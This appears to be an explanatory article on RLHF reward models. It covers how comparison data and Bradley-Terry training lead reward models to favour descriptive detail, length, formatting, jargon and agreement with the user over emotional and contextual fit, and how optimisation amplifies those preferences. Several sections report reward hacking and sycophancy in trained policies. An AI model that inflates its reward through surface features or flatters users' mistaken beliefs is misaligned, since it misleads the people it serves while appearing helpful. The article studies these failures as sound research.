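# Reward models that favour descriptive detail and other surface features over emotional and contextual fidelity

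## How a reward model learns from comparisons, and how surface features enter

A reward model scores how good a response to a prompt is. Developers train it on human choices between pairs of responses, then use its scores to train a language model or to select among its outputs. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and optimise the language model against that reward model. Researchers call the language model being optimised the *policy*.

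Reward models are most useful where no program can check the answer, as with a condolence or a short story. A known weakness on such tasks is that they can score a response highly for its length, ornate description or caring tone even when it gets the situation or the feelings involved wrong.

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died suddenly on Tuesday, a week after the two of them quarrelled, and then writes that she keeps picking up her phone to ring him. A plain reply might be: "Of course you do. The two of you weren't finished talking." A more descriptive one might be: "Grief rolls in like a slate-grey tide, salt on the lips, gulls crying over an empty harbour. Hold close the golden hours at his bedside, and let their warmth carry you towards peace." The second reply has far more detail, but there was no time at his bedside, and talk of golden hours does little for a woman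 who feels guilty about a quarrel.

*Descriptiveness* is the amount of sensory, scenic or explanatory detail in a response, whether or not the detail serves it. *Emotional fidelity* is how well the feeling a response expresses or answers fits the person, character or moment. *Contextual fidelity* is how well a response fits the earlier conversation or story, its characters, its facts and the request. The imaginary bedside is a failure of contextual fidelity. The same terms apply to fiction, where the grieving woman would be a character and a reader would judge whether the prose is true to her. Descriptiveness is a *surface feature* because a program can detect it without assessing whether the response suits its context. A script that counts adjectives would pick out the harbour reply but could not detect that the bedside doesn't fit.

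*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes spurious features from structurally relevant ones. A feature is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number for some interpretable surface attribute. It is structurally relevant if the expected true quality of the response still varies with it when the prompt and all other features are held fixed. Otherwise, it is spurious. By this test, descriptiveness is not spurious for every prompt, since someone who asks for a description of a harbour at dawn wants descriptive detail.

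### From choices to scores

The training data are comparisons. Each one holds a prompt, two responses and a rater's choice between them. To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives every response a score r and links the scores to choices like this:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of three points about 95%.

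Training adjusts the reward model's parameters so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. For a single comparison, the loss in Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, is the standard one:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. If the rater's choice scores one point above the alternative, the loss is 0.31; if it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31. The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding five points to every response to a prompt doesn't change it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that differences between rewards predict preferences, while a single score has no probabilistic meaning.

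Lambert contrasts RLHF with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to predict the next word of an example text. RLHF trains on whole responses, using the contrast between a better one and a worse one. That gives it flexibility, but it also means that a single judgment covers everything in the response, including both its descriptive detail and its sympathy.

Not every scorer has the same build. *RightDiff* (2026) and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sort the current ones into the same families:

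- A *scalar reward model* outputs one number and no explanation. *RRC* (2026) describes the usual construction: developers take a pretrained language model, feed it the prompt and the response together, and convert its final internal representation into a score through a linear projection, which is a weighted sum. Such models are cheap to run and often strong on data like their training data, but as *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* notes, they give no account of why one response beat another.
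- A *generative reward model* writes out its reasoning before it commits to a preference or a score.
- An *LLM judge* is a general language model that a developer prompts to compare or score responses, with no special training for the task. It brings broad world knowledge. It also applies no structured procedure, and *RightDiff* considers it prone to stylistic shortcuts for that reason.

Most of the mathematics below concerns scalar reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The part about optimisation applies to any scorer whose output a developer turns into a number and trains on, because the policy responds only to that number.

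### Why a companion of quality earns a reward of its own

Suppose two replies differ only in how detailed they are, and raters choose the more detailed one 60% of the time. The loss is lowest when the model's predicted probability matches that 60%, which happens when the model scores the more detailed reply higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.405 points.

The same bonus can arise when raters have no preference for detail. Suppose they always choose the better-fitting reply, which happens to be the more detailed one in 60% of pairs. A reward model that can detect detail but not fit minimises its loss by giving detail a bonus of ln(1.5). If the model also has a partial detector of fit, one that is right 80% of the time and whose errors are unrelated to detail, the bonus does not shrink. Detail and the detector's output are separate evidence about which reply won, and under these assumptions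 their log-odds add. The bonus would be redundant only if the detector were perfect.

Whether a reward model learns the real quality or a surface feature therefore depends heavily on how hard the quality is to detect and how much the data reveal about the reasons for a choice. The experiments on these two points used box colours, artificial features and handwritten digits. None measured descriptiveness, so applying their results to ornate prose is an inference, though a natural one.

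Comparisons give a reward model almost no information about why annotators made their choices. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, observe that a binary choice conveys at most one bit of information, so the reward model can attribute the choice to any feature that correlates with it. In their robotics example, a developer wants an arm to pick up a box big enough for toys, and every comparison shows a large red box against a small blue one. Annotators always choose the large red box, so a reward model can reach zero training error by relying on colour. When it is later given a choice between a large blue box and a small red one, it may favour the small red one. To address this, the researchers collect a short stated reason with each choice.

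Lambert's textbook has an example closer to the grieving daughter. A user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one says the stress is normal, then suggests doing a single practice run and picking the one or two points that are most important to remember. Most people would choose the second answer, but it is both warmer and more specific about what to do tonight, and a rater's click does not record which of those qualities led to the choice.

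Neither more comparisons of the same kind nor high accuracy on new ones would show whether a reward model relies on a spurious feature. Lamparth and colleagues stress that many reward functions explain the same preference data whatever the sample size, so a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. In simulated control tasks, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that learned rewards predicted held-out preferences about as accurately as those in the training set, but policies trained on those rewards did very badly under the true reward. The held-out pairs share the coincidental patterns of the training pairs, so a reward model that relies on those patterns still predicts the held-out preferences accurately.

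When several features could explain the data, how easily a network can detect each one helps determine which it uses. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the right answer, from its availability, or how easily a network can extract it. The experiments used artificial datasets with a core feature that matched the label 90% of the time and a shortcut feature that was less reliable but more available. When the shortcut matched the label 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's amplitude in the input, networks relied on it more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it, and greater depth increased it.

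Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network stops relying on a shortcut. They treat learning as compression. A solution's total length is the number of bits needed to describe it, plus the excess bits it needs per training label times the number of labels. In an invented example, a rule based on detail takes 100 bits to describe and 0.10 excess bits per comparison, while a rule based on fit takes 5,000 bits to describe and 0.02 excess bits per comparison. The rule based on fit has the shorter total length only after 4,900 / 0.08 = 61,250 comparisons. On images of digits, with colour as the shortcut and shape as the true cause, they found that trained networks switched between features in the order the theory predicts.

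The theory also explains why the boxes are such a hard case. Colour and size predict the annotators' choices equally well there, so the more complex rule gains no accuracy to offset its added complexity. More data help only if they include pairs in which the easy feature and the real one predict different choices.

There is some evidence about where emotional fidelity would fall on this scale. *One Bias After Another* (2026) divides the biases of reward models into simple ones, such as length, which correspond to single linear directions in the model's internal representation, and complex ones, such as sycophancy (undue agreement with the user), which depend on context and are hard to capture that way. A scalar reward model ends in a weighted sum, so any feature that lies along a single direction can affect the score directly. Learning to detect that the harbour reply is wrong for this woman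 is probably harder than learning to detect length, because the model has to combine the quarrel, the sudden death and the phone.

### Selecting and training with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* selection, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show that best-of-n is exactly equivalent to reweighting the policy's responses by their rank. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny bonus for descriptive detail can have the same effect as a large one when the candidates are otherwise close. If 10% of a policy's responses are highly descriptive and sixteen candidates tie on everything else, a descriptive one wins whenever at least one is present. The probability of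 this is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy. In a common variant, the policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Responses with a positive remainder become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant for counselling and fiction. Suppose two of sixteen responses are descriptive and each receive a reward bonus of 0.405, with all else equal. After the subtraction, the descriptive responses are at +0.35 and the others at −0.05, so the update favours detail without any check on whether the prompt called for it.

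Left alone, this process would chase the highest score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, give the usual reasons for it: to prevent over-optimisation of the reward and to preserve the quality of the language. The objective is

maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

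KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under this objective has a known form, which Lamparth and colleagues state as

new probability of a response ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

A small β means weak restraint and strong optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse quantity, so in their formulas a large β means strong optimisation.) Unlike in best-of-n, the size of the reward matters here, because multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. Two reward models that rank every pair of responses identically can therefore produce different policies.

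### The amplification in numbers

Write the reward of a response as a bonus b for the feature, if the feature is present, plus everything else. Add up the new probabilities of all responses that have the feature, and separately those of all responses that lack it. If the feature is unrelated to everything else in the reward, the remaining terms are the same on both sides and cancel. What survives is

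new odds of the feature = old odds × exp(b / β)

With b = 0.405 and β = 0.1, the factor is exp(4.05), or about 58. A feature present in 10% of the starting model's responses has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 58 raises the odds to about 6.4 to 1, or a share of about 86%.

For a bonus learned from a simple preference rate, the factor also equals the raters' odds raised to the power 1 / β, in this case 1.5 to the tenth power. Other cases can be calculated the same way, and the table shows the share of responses with the feature after full optimisation, starting from 10%.

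| Raters choose the more detailed of two otherwise equal replies | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% of the time | 12% | 23% | 45% |
| 60% of the time | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 65% of the time | 17% | 71% | 98% |

With β = 1, the raters' preference barely changes how often the feature appears. With β = 0.1, even a 55 to 45 preference raises the feature from a tenth of responses to nearly half. Lamparth and colleagues use a lower value, β = 0.02, in one of their language-model runs. By the formula, a feature with a 60% preference would then appear in practically every response. However, that run lasted 600 steps and may not have come near the optimum.

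The calculation makes strong assumptions. It treats the feature as either present or absent, although detail comes in degrees, and as unrelated to the rest of the reward. It also assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' 60% exactly and that the optimisation has gone all the way. Shapira and colleagues make similar idealisations, but they also treat the case in which the feature is related to the rest of the reward. In that case, whether the feature becomes more or less common depends on whether the average of exp(reward / β) is higher among responses with it or among those without it. A few plain replies with extremely high scores could therefore reverse the direction. Their formula also shows that a feature the starting model never produces cannot become more common, and that one already present in almost every response can grow only slightly.

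In the idealised case, whether the bonus is positive depends on the average of the raters' log-odds over pairs that set a response with the feature against one without it, not on whether the feature wins a majority of choices. Suppose the detailed reply wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where it is badly misjudged. It wins 54% of choices overall, yet the average log-odds are about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly penalises detail. Strong rejection of a florid condolence could therefore outweigh mild approval of detail in many other pairs, provided the data contain enough such cases for the reward model to learn how strong the rejection is.

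### Three faults that look alike

A policy that describes too much may have learned it for quite different reasons, and each calls for a different repair.

Raters may really like the detail, in which case they would choose it again after a slow second reading and the reward model is right to score it highly. If there is a fault, it is that the model applies one average taste everywhere, so the bonus that detail earns on requests for scenery also goes to the harbour reply. The model needs to learn when raters prefer detail. Better raters would not help, because these raters already chose what they like.

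Alternatively, raters may use the detail as a shortcut. A tired or hurried person takes the longer, more polished reply as a sign of effort without checking it against the conversation. Shapira and colleagues suggest a related mechanism for sycophancy, in which a rater may favour a response because it feels more supportive or emotionally aligned with the user, even if the rater doesn't share the user's belief. Hiring more raters does not fix a shortcut they all share. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), deviations that are independent from one judgement to the next average out, whereas a systematic shift can persist, enter the reward model and change the odds of responses after training. Researchers can tell a shortcut from a taste for detail by having people judge the same pairs again with time and a reason to read closely, because only a taste will persist.

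In other cases the raters' preference for a surface feature is weak or absent, and the reward model exaggerates it. The best-documented case is length. Wang and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which raters chose the longer response in 56–63% of comparisons across open datasets, and reward models trained on such data developed a strong correlation between length and reward. They attribute the defect to both the data and the learning process, since length does predict the choices and training produced a model that exploits this. Several weak preferences can also combine. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that length, sentiment and politeness each had a weak effect alone but could amplify bias together. Because Bradley-Terry scores add up, three unrelated features that raters favour 55% of the time each would give a joint bonus of 0.6. At β = 0.1, that bonus would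 multiply the odds of a response with all three features, against an equal one with none, by about 410.

Researchers can test whether a reward model exaggerates raters' preference for detail by giving both the raters and the model the same pairs, matched on everything but detail, and converting the model's reward gap into a predicted choice rate. If raters choose the more detailed option 60% of the time, a gap of 0.4 matches their preference. A gap of 1.5 would predict 82%, and the extra 22 percentage points would come from the model rather than the raters.

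A reward model can pass that test and still produce a policy that overuses a surface feature. In the worked example, the share of descriptive responses rises from 10% to 86% even though the reward model reproduces the raters' 60% exactly, because training rewards higher scores, not matching how often people choose detail. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, add that such features are easier for a policy to produce than real improvements, which makes optimisation more likely to settle on them. *Reward hacking* occurs when the score rises this way while the quality it stands for stays level or falls. It may not be visible in any single response. Baldo and colleagues, discussing habits they found in their own training runs, note that starting one reply with "Okay" is harmless, but starting most replies with it is not.

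## What raters' choices contain: correlations in preference data

Large sets of raters' choices are public, so researchers don't need to hire new raters to look for features that predict those choices. They can then compare the choices with a reward model's scores to help determine whether a fault comes from the raters or the model.

The studies below cover length, confident tone, agreement with the user, and a set of features that an algorithm found in the data. None of them isolates descriptiveness or emotional fidelity, though a few of the features the algorithm found come close.

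### Relating a feature to a choice

The method has three steps:

1. Give both responses in a pair a value for the feature. It can be a word count, or a language model's verdict on which reply is more empathetic.
2. Subtract one value from the other.
3. Fit a logistic regression, which predicts the rater's choice from the differences:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(w₁ × difference in detail + w₂ × difference in length + ...)

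This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score written as a weighted sum of named features. Each weight is the amount a feature adds to the log-odds that a response is preferred when the other features in the formula are equal.

Leaving a feature out of an analysis can give a misleading answer. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs of replies, one reply is more detailed, and that this reply is longer in 800 pairs and shorter in 200. Raters ignore detail and choose the longer reply 60% of the time. The more detailed reply then wins 480 of the 800 pairs and 80 of the 200, or 56% overall, so an analyst who looks only at detail will wrongly conclude that raters like it.

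Adding length as a second feature corrects the mistake. If each difference is coded as +1 or −1, the two weights must add up to 0.405, the bonus that matches a 60% preference, where the detailed reply is longer. Where it is shorter, the weight on detail minus the weight on length must equal −0.405. The only solution is a weight of 0 on detail and 0.405 on length. If the detailed reply had instead won 64% of comparisons where it was longer and 44% where it was shorter, its overall rate would be 60%, but the weight on detail would be 0.17, which predicts that it would win only 54% of comparisons between replies of equal length.

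The 200 unusual pairs make this possible. If the detailed reply were always the longer one, any split of the 0.405 between detail and length would fit equally well. However, holding length fixed can hide some of the effect of detail. Describing a scene makes a reply longer, so raters who enjoy the description will seem to enjoy length. The weight on detail then shows only whether raters prefer more detail among replies of the same length.

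### Length

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how often the preferred response was the longer one in three datasets. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and correlated its scores with length across eight responses to the same prompt.

| Dataset | Where the labels come from | Longer response preferred | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
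| WebGPT | Annotators comparing answers to questions | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Stack | Upvotes on technical answers | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Prompts that told a model to write better or worse replies | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The range matches the 56–63% cited earlier as raters' preference, but only the WebGPT figure comes from annotators, because no person chose between the RLCD responses.

The reward model appears to exaggerate raters' mild preference for longer responses. The correlation of 0.72 between its scores and length doesn't prove this alone, because a reward model that added a tiny bonus for length and ignored everything else would show a correlation close to 1. Tracking the model's confidence during training gives better evidence. On most pairs, the gap between its two scores stayed near zero. Where the gap was large, the model usually favoured the longer response, and this accounted for most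 of its confident mistakes. A bonus that matched raters' 55.7% preference would add about 0.23 points, too little for a confident prediction unless raters are far more consistent when the difference in length is large.

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data so that longer and shorter responses won equally often. On WebGPT, this removed the correlation with length, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. Balancing discards pairs, which may explain some of the fall, but the original model had evidently learned little besides length. On Stack, the balanced model kept an accuracy of 61.9% with almost no correlation. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing, so it cannot be entirely due to longer responses winning more often.

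Policies trained on these reward models gained reward largely by writing longer responses. On WebGPT, the average response grew from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words), and only 2% of the gain in reward came from higher scores among responses of similar length. The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Simulated raters preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained on the real reward model. These raters were language models, which may also be biased towards longer responses.

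Singhal and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for this success. The penalty for drifting from the starting model discourages repetitive padding, so the policy may have had to fill the extra space with more descriptive text, though they didn't measure descriptiveness.

### Confident prose and missed errors

The preference for length is the one most clearly due to the reward model, but the evidence suggests that the preference for assertiveness comes from the raters. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, mostly from language models. One group of crowdworkers scored their overall quality from 1 to 5. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error, if any, each text contained. The researchers then used a regression to relate the errors to the quality scores.

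Raters penalised refusals to answer the most. They penalised factual errors much less, and likewise *inconsistency*, which means misrepresenting or changing information in the request and is the error closest to the imaginary bedside in the harbour reply. The crowdworkers weren't careless in general, since they put responses to a different request, which the researchers had slipped in, below the genuine alternative more than 97% of the time. Raters can therefore notice when a reply answers the wrong question and still give little weight to a wrong detail.

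A second experiment tested whether tone hides such errors. The researchers used hidden instructions to make language models write either cautiously or authoritatively, then checked 300 examples for each error type themselves. Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors and inconsistencies than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers knew their own hypothesis when they annotated, and they acknowledge that their annotations aren't strictly unbiased. The comparison did not involve a reward model, so a reward model cannot explain the missed errors.

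Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68). Hosking and colleagues do not establish whether confident prose raises the score or good answers tend to sound confident. Ornate or tender prose might hide a misreading of someone's situation in the same way, but the experiment did not vary ornament or warmth.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied the regression method to 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features. The labels predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently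 among the strongest predictors, though truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

To compare raters with a reward model, the researchers wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, preferred a persuasive reply that agreed with the user over a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure doesn't separate a preference for agreement from a preference for detail, because only the agreeing reply gave reasons. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the agreeing reply for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Like the reward model, crowdworkers usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

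Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revise this account in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, arguing that agreement is often right because the user's claim may be valid. They had a language model grade how strongly each reply validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. Their main measure is how often raters preferred the more validating reply, minus how often they preferred the less validating one. This difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' replies. It was only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries.

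Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, but their measure includes many ties, from 40% of pairs in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Tied pairs give a reward model no direct evidence about validation. Among the remaining pairs, raters preferred the more validating reply about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the 60% in the earlier worked example, so strong optimisation could greatly amplify this "weak" preference. However, the counts don't control for length, and Lamparth and colleagues report that length and sycophancy are linked in language models' responses, so part of the 59% may be due to length.

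The preference for validation varied with the type of claim and the dataset. For valid factual claims, where validation is not a fault, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Arena voters favoured validation most strongly in a category where the user was wrong, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred resistance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ, since an Arena voter may pick a personal favourite, whereas the Community Alignment task draws more attention to values.

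Even where the raters were right, a reward model trained mostly on valid claims may learn to reward agreement whether or not a claim is valid. It could learn to reward a caring tone indiscriminately in the same way.

### Features that nobody chose in advance

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses an algorithm to find features in preference data, because a list drawn up in advance can miss features nobody thought of. The researchers convert both responses in each pair into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents each difference with about four of 32 learned features. A language model reads pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it. The researchers keep the description only if it also matches the feature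 on 300 other pairs. They then regress the raters' choices on each feature, controlling for the difference in length.

They applied this to seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. The table gives some of the effects, in percentage points of win rate at equal length. LMArena is the later name of Chatbot Arena.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
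|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Avoids sexual or intimate role-play and description | −14 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps rather than abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing without critique | +12 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice rather than clarifying questions | +7 |
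| PRISM (often on contentious topics) | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement rather than practical guidance | +10 |

Raters' preferences about tone conflict across datasets. Raters favour flippant jokes in the Reddit and LMArena data but disfavour them in HH-RLHF. They favour an informal, expressive tone in LMArena but disfavour it in PRISM. Mixing these datasets trains the reward model on contradictory evidence about tone.

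Raters in Community Alignment clearly prefer concrete, practical suggestions, and they mark down cultural or spiritual reflections that take the place of practical details. This doesn't show that they like descriptive details such as slate-grey tides. If anything, the harbour reply resembles the reflections more than the suggestions.

Emotional content made almost no difference in the same dataset. A focus on personal emotions, empathy and psychological well-being had a weight of −0.02, so each standard deviation increase was associated with about 2% lower odds of a response being chosen. But this feature measures how much a response focuses on emotions, not whether its emotional tone suits the context. Raters may have rewarded fitting sympathy and penalised misplaced sympathy, so that the two effects cancelled out.

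The role-play result is more robust than most. Movva and colleagues checked whether it simply reflected a dislike of refusals, and the effect persisted both when they controlled for refusals and when they removed every pair containing one. The result shows that LMArena voters want intimate role-play, but not whether they prefer a character who stays true to the story.

The fault in LMArena's data comes at least partly from the voters, who tend to vote against refusals even when the alternative is toxic. When Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly, a reward model trained on the data scored 46.2% on a safety test, compared with 8.9% for the base model and 25% for guessing. Accuracy on other skills barely changed.

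The same votes rank chatbots, so raters' preference for formatting can raise a chatbot's position on the leaderboard. Analysts can control for style with a regression that includes a weight for each chatbot and the differences in length and formatting between responses. The weights then show how the chatbots compare when style is equal. Movva and colleagues instead adjusted for unsafe votes by reversing labels, as before. This changed the scores of 16 of 30 chatbots by at least 50 Elo points. A 50-point lead corresponds to winning about 57% of votes.

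The features found in preference data depend on the search method. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) compresses preference data into written principles. When Movva and colleagues ran that method on five datasets, 28 of its 50 principles significantly predicted choices, compared with 43 of the 50 features found by their own method. The principles were also more general than the features, and none captured the preference for formatting in LMArena.

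The analysis hardly captures contextual fidelity, because it embeds the responses without the prompts. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability cut a response's win rate by 34 points, although three-quarters of the annotators described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers read the examples and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. The regression had therefore treated raters' objection to irrelevant content as a dislike of the topic. A reward model could make the same mistake and give a low score to a reply that mentions sustainability even when the user asked for an eco-friendly holiday.

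### Cause and careful reading

A regression can control only for features that someone has measured. Word counts are exact, but fit with a conversation is hard to score, so a regression can attribute the effect of fit to detail, just as a reward model can. Movva and colleagues say they cannot be sure their features cause the raters' choices. They add that a reward model can learn a feature whether or not it causes those choices, so a correlation is a useful warning even when the feature isn't what motivated the raters.

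Asking raters for their reasons helps a little. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33% for four random inactive features. But people often explain their own choices poorly, and a rater swayed by confident prose is unlikely to write that down.

A recorded choice also can't show what the rater would have picked after a closer reading. Hosking and colleagues came closest to testing this when they checked responses carefully themselves and found errors that crowdworkers had missed. But they did not point out those errors to the crowdworkers and ask them to score the responses again.

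When someone judges a condolence, who they are matters as well as how carefully they read. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose responses as if they had written the request themselves. A crowdworker imagining a bereavement might find the description of golden hours at the bedside kind. The daughter would know at once that the scene was invented, but the dataset would contain only the crowdworker's choice.

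## Controlled rewrites that change one feature

Controlled rewrites can help separate features that a regression on raters' choices may fail to distinguish. A researcher has a language model add or remove one feature of a response while changing as little else as possible, then compares the reward model's scores for the two versions. These two versions form a *counterfactual pair*.

The studies below changed length, formatting, jargon, agreement, emotional tone and specific detail. Specific detail is the closest of these to descriptive detail, but in these studies it mostly means figures, cited authorities and technical terms rather than sights and sounds.

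### Rewriting twice

A language model asked to change one feature of a text usually changes others too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that GPT-4o corrects typos even when the prompt tells it to change nothing except the target feature. In one example, a reward model gives a score of −7.6 to a film review that opens with a vowel and is full of typos. GPT-4o rewrites the review to open with a consonant but also fixes the spelling, and the score rises to −5.6. Anyone using those two scores to measure the effect of the opening letter would attribute the whole two-point rise to it.

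RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators) corrects this by rewriting a second time. GPT-4o restores the opening vowel, the typos stay fixed, and the score remains −5.6. Both rewrites now carry the rewriter's traces, so the difference between them, which is zero, reflects only the opening letter. For a response that lacks the feature, the procedure is:

1. Rewrite the response to add the feature.
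2. Rewrite the result to remove the feature again.
3. Subtract the second rewrite's score from the first's, and average this difference over many responses.

If a response already has the feature, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The average effects of adding and removing a feature can differ, because adding detail to plain replies may raise the reward more than removing it from detailed replies lowers it. If a policy starts out writing plainly, the effect of adding detail is more relevant.

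Reber and colleagues tested RATE on cases where they knew the answer. They added more and more typos to reviews that opened with a vowel, then estimated how much the opening letter affected the score. The true effect should be about zero. RATE's estimate stayed near zero as the typos increased, while single rewrites and simple averages of the original scores both showed a growing penalty for opening with a vowel.

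On public reward models, RATE also gave much smaller effects of length than simple averages did. The researchers suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation, which is a reason to be cautious about raw correlations between reward and length. This doesn't contradict Singhal and colleagues' finding that policies gained reward largely by producing longer responses, although some of that gain may have come because those responses included more content.

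The method is exact only if two assumptions hold. The rewriter's unwanted changes must not depend on whether it is adding or removing the feature, and those changes must shift the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Someone also has to judge whether the rewrites are good enough. The wording of the instruction matters too, because "more helpful" and "more helpful, with additional relevant information" define different features.

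### Five features, with human votes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE to build pairs for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness (many non-specific claims in place of a few specific ones). GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature and wrote both versions of every answer. Four scalar reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons, scored the versions. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between them, and three people voted on each pair.

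The study has two main measures:

- The *skew rate* is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- The *miscalibration rate* is the share of pairs in which the model's preference differs from the human majority's.

A good reward model would have a skew rate close to people's and a miscalibration rate of zero. A matching skew rate is not enough, because if people choose the list in half of the pairs and the model chooses it only in the other half, their skew rates are identical but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

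On average, the reward models conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Across the five features, the mean correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for the reward model and −0.12 for people. The results behind these averages vary widely, as the table shows. The last column shows results from a retraining experiment described below.

| Feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Change in miscalibration after retraining, in points (95% interval) |
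|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About as often | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | About 50% | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

People seem to have a real preference for structured answers. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5% of the time when only one of the two was structured. When the researchers isolated structure from other features, people and reward models both chose the structured answer far more often than that, and they disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. The preference therefore did not originate with the reward models, although they may still favour structure where prose would serve better.

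Ordinary comparisons can mislead about whether people like jargon. In training comparisons where only one answer contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, but people chose the jargon version in only 20.9% of pairs that differed only in jargon. This is plausibly because jargon tends to accompany knowledgeable answers, and people dislike it when the knowledge is equal. The reward models chose the jargon version in 47.5% of these pairs, so they did not favour jargon overall, but they had not learned people's preference for the plainer version. They disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs, while a rule that always picked the plainer version would have disagreed on about 21%.

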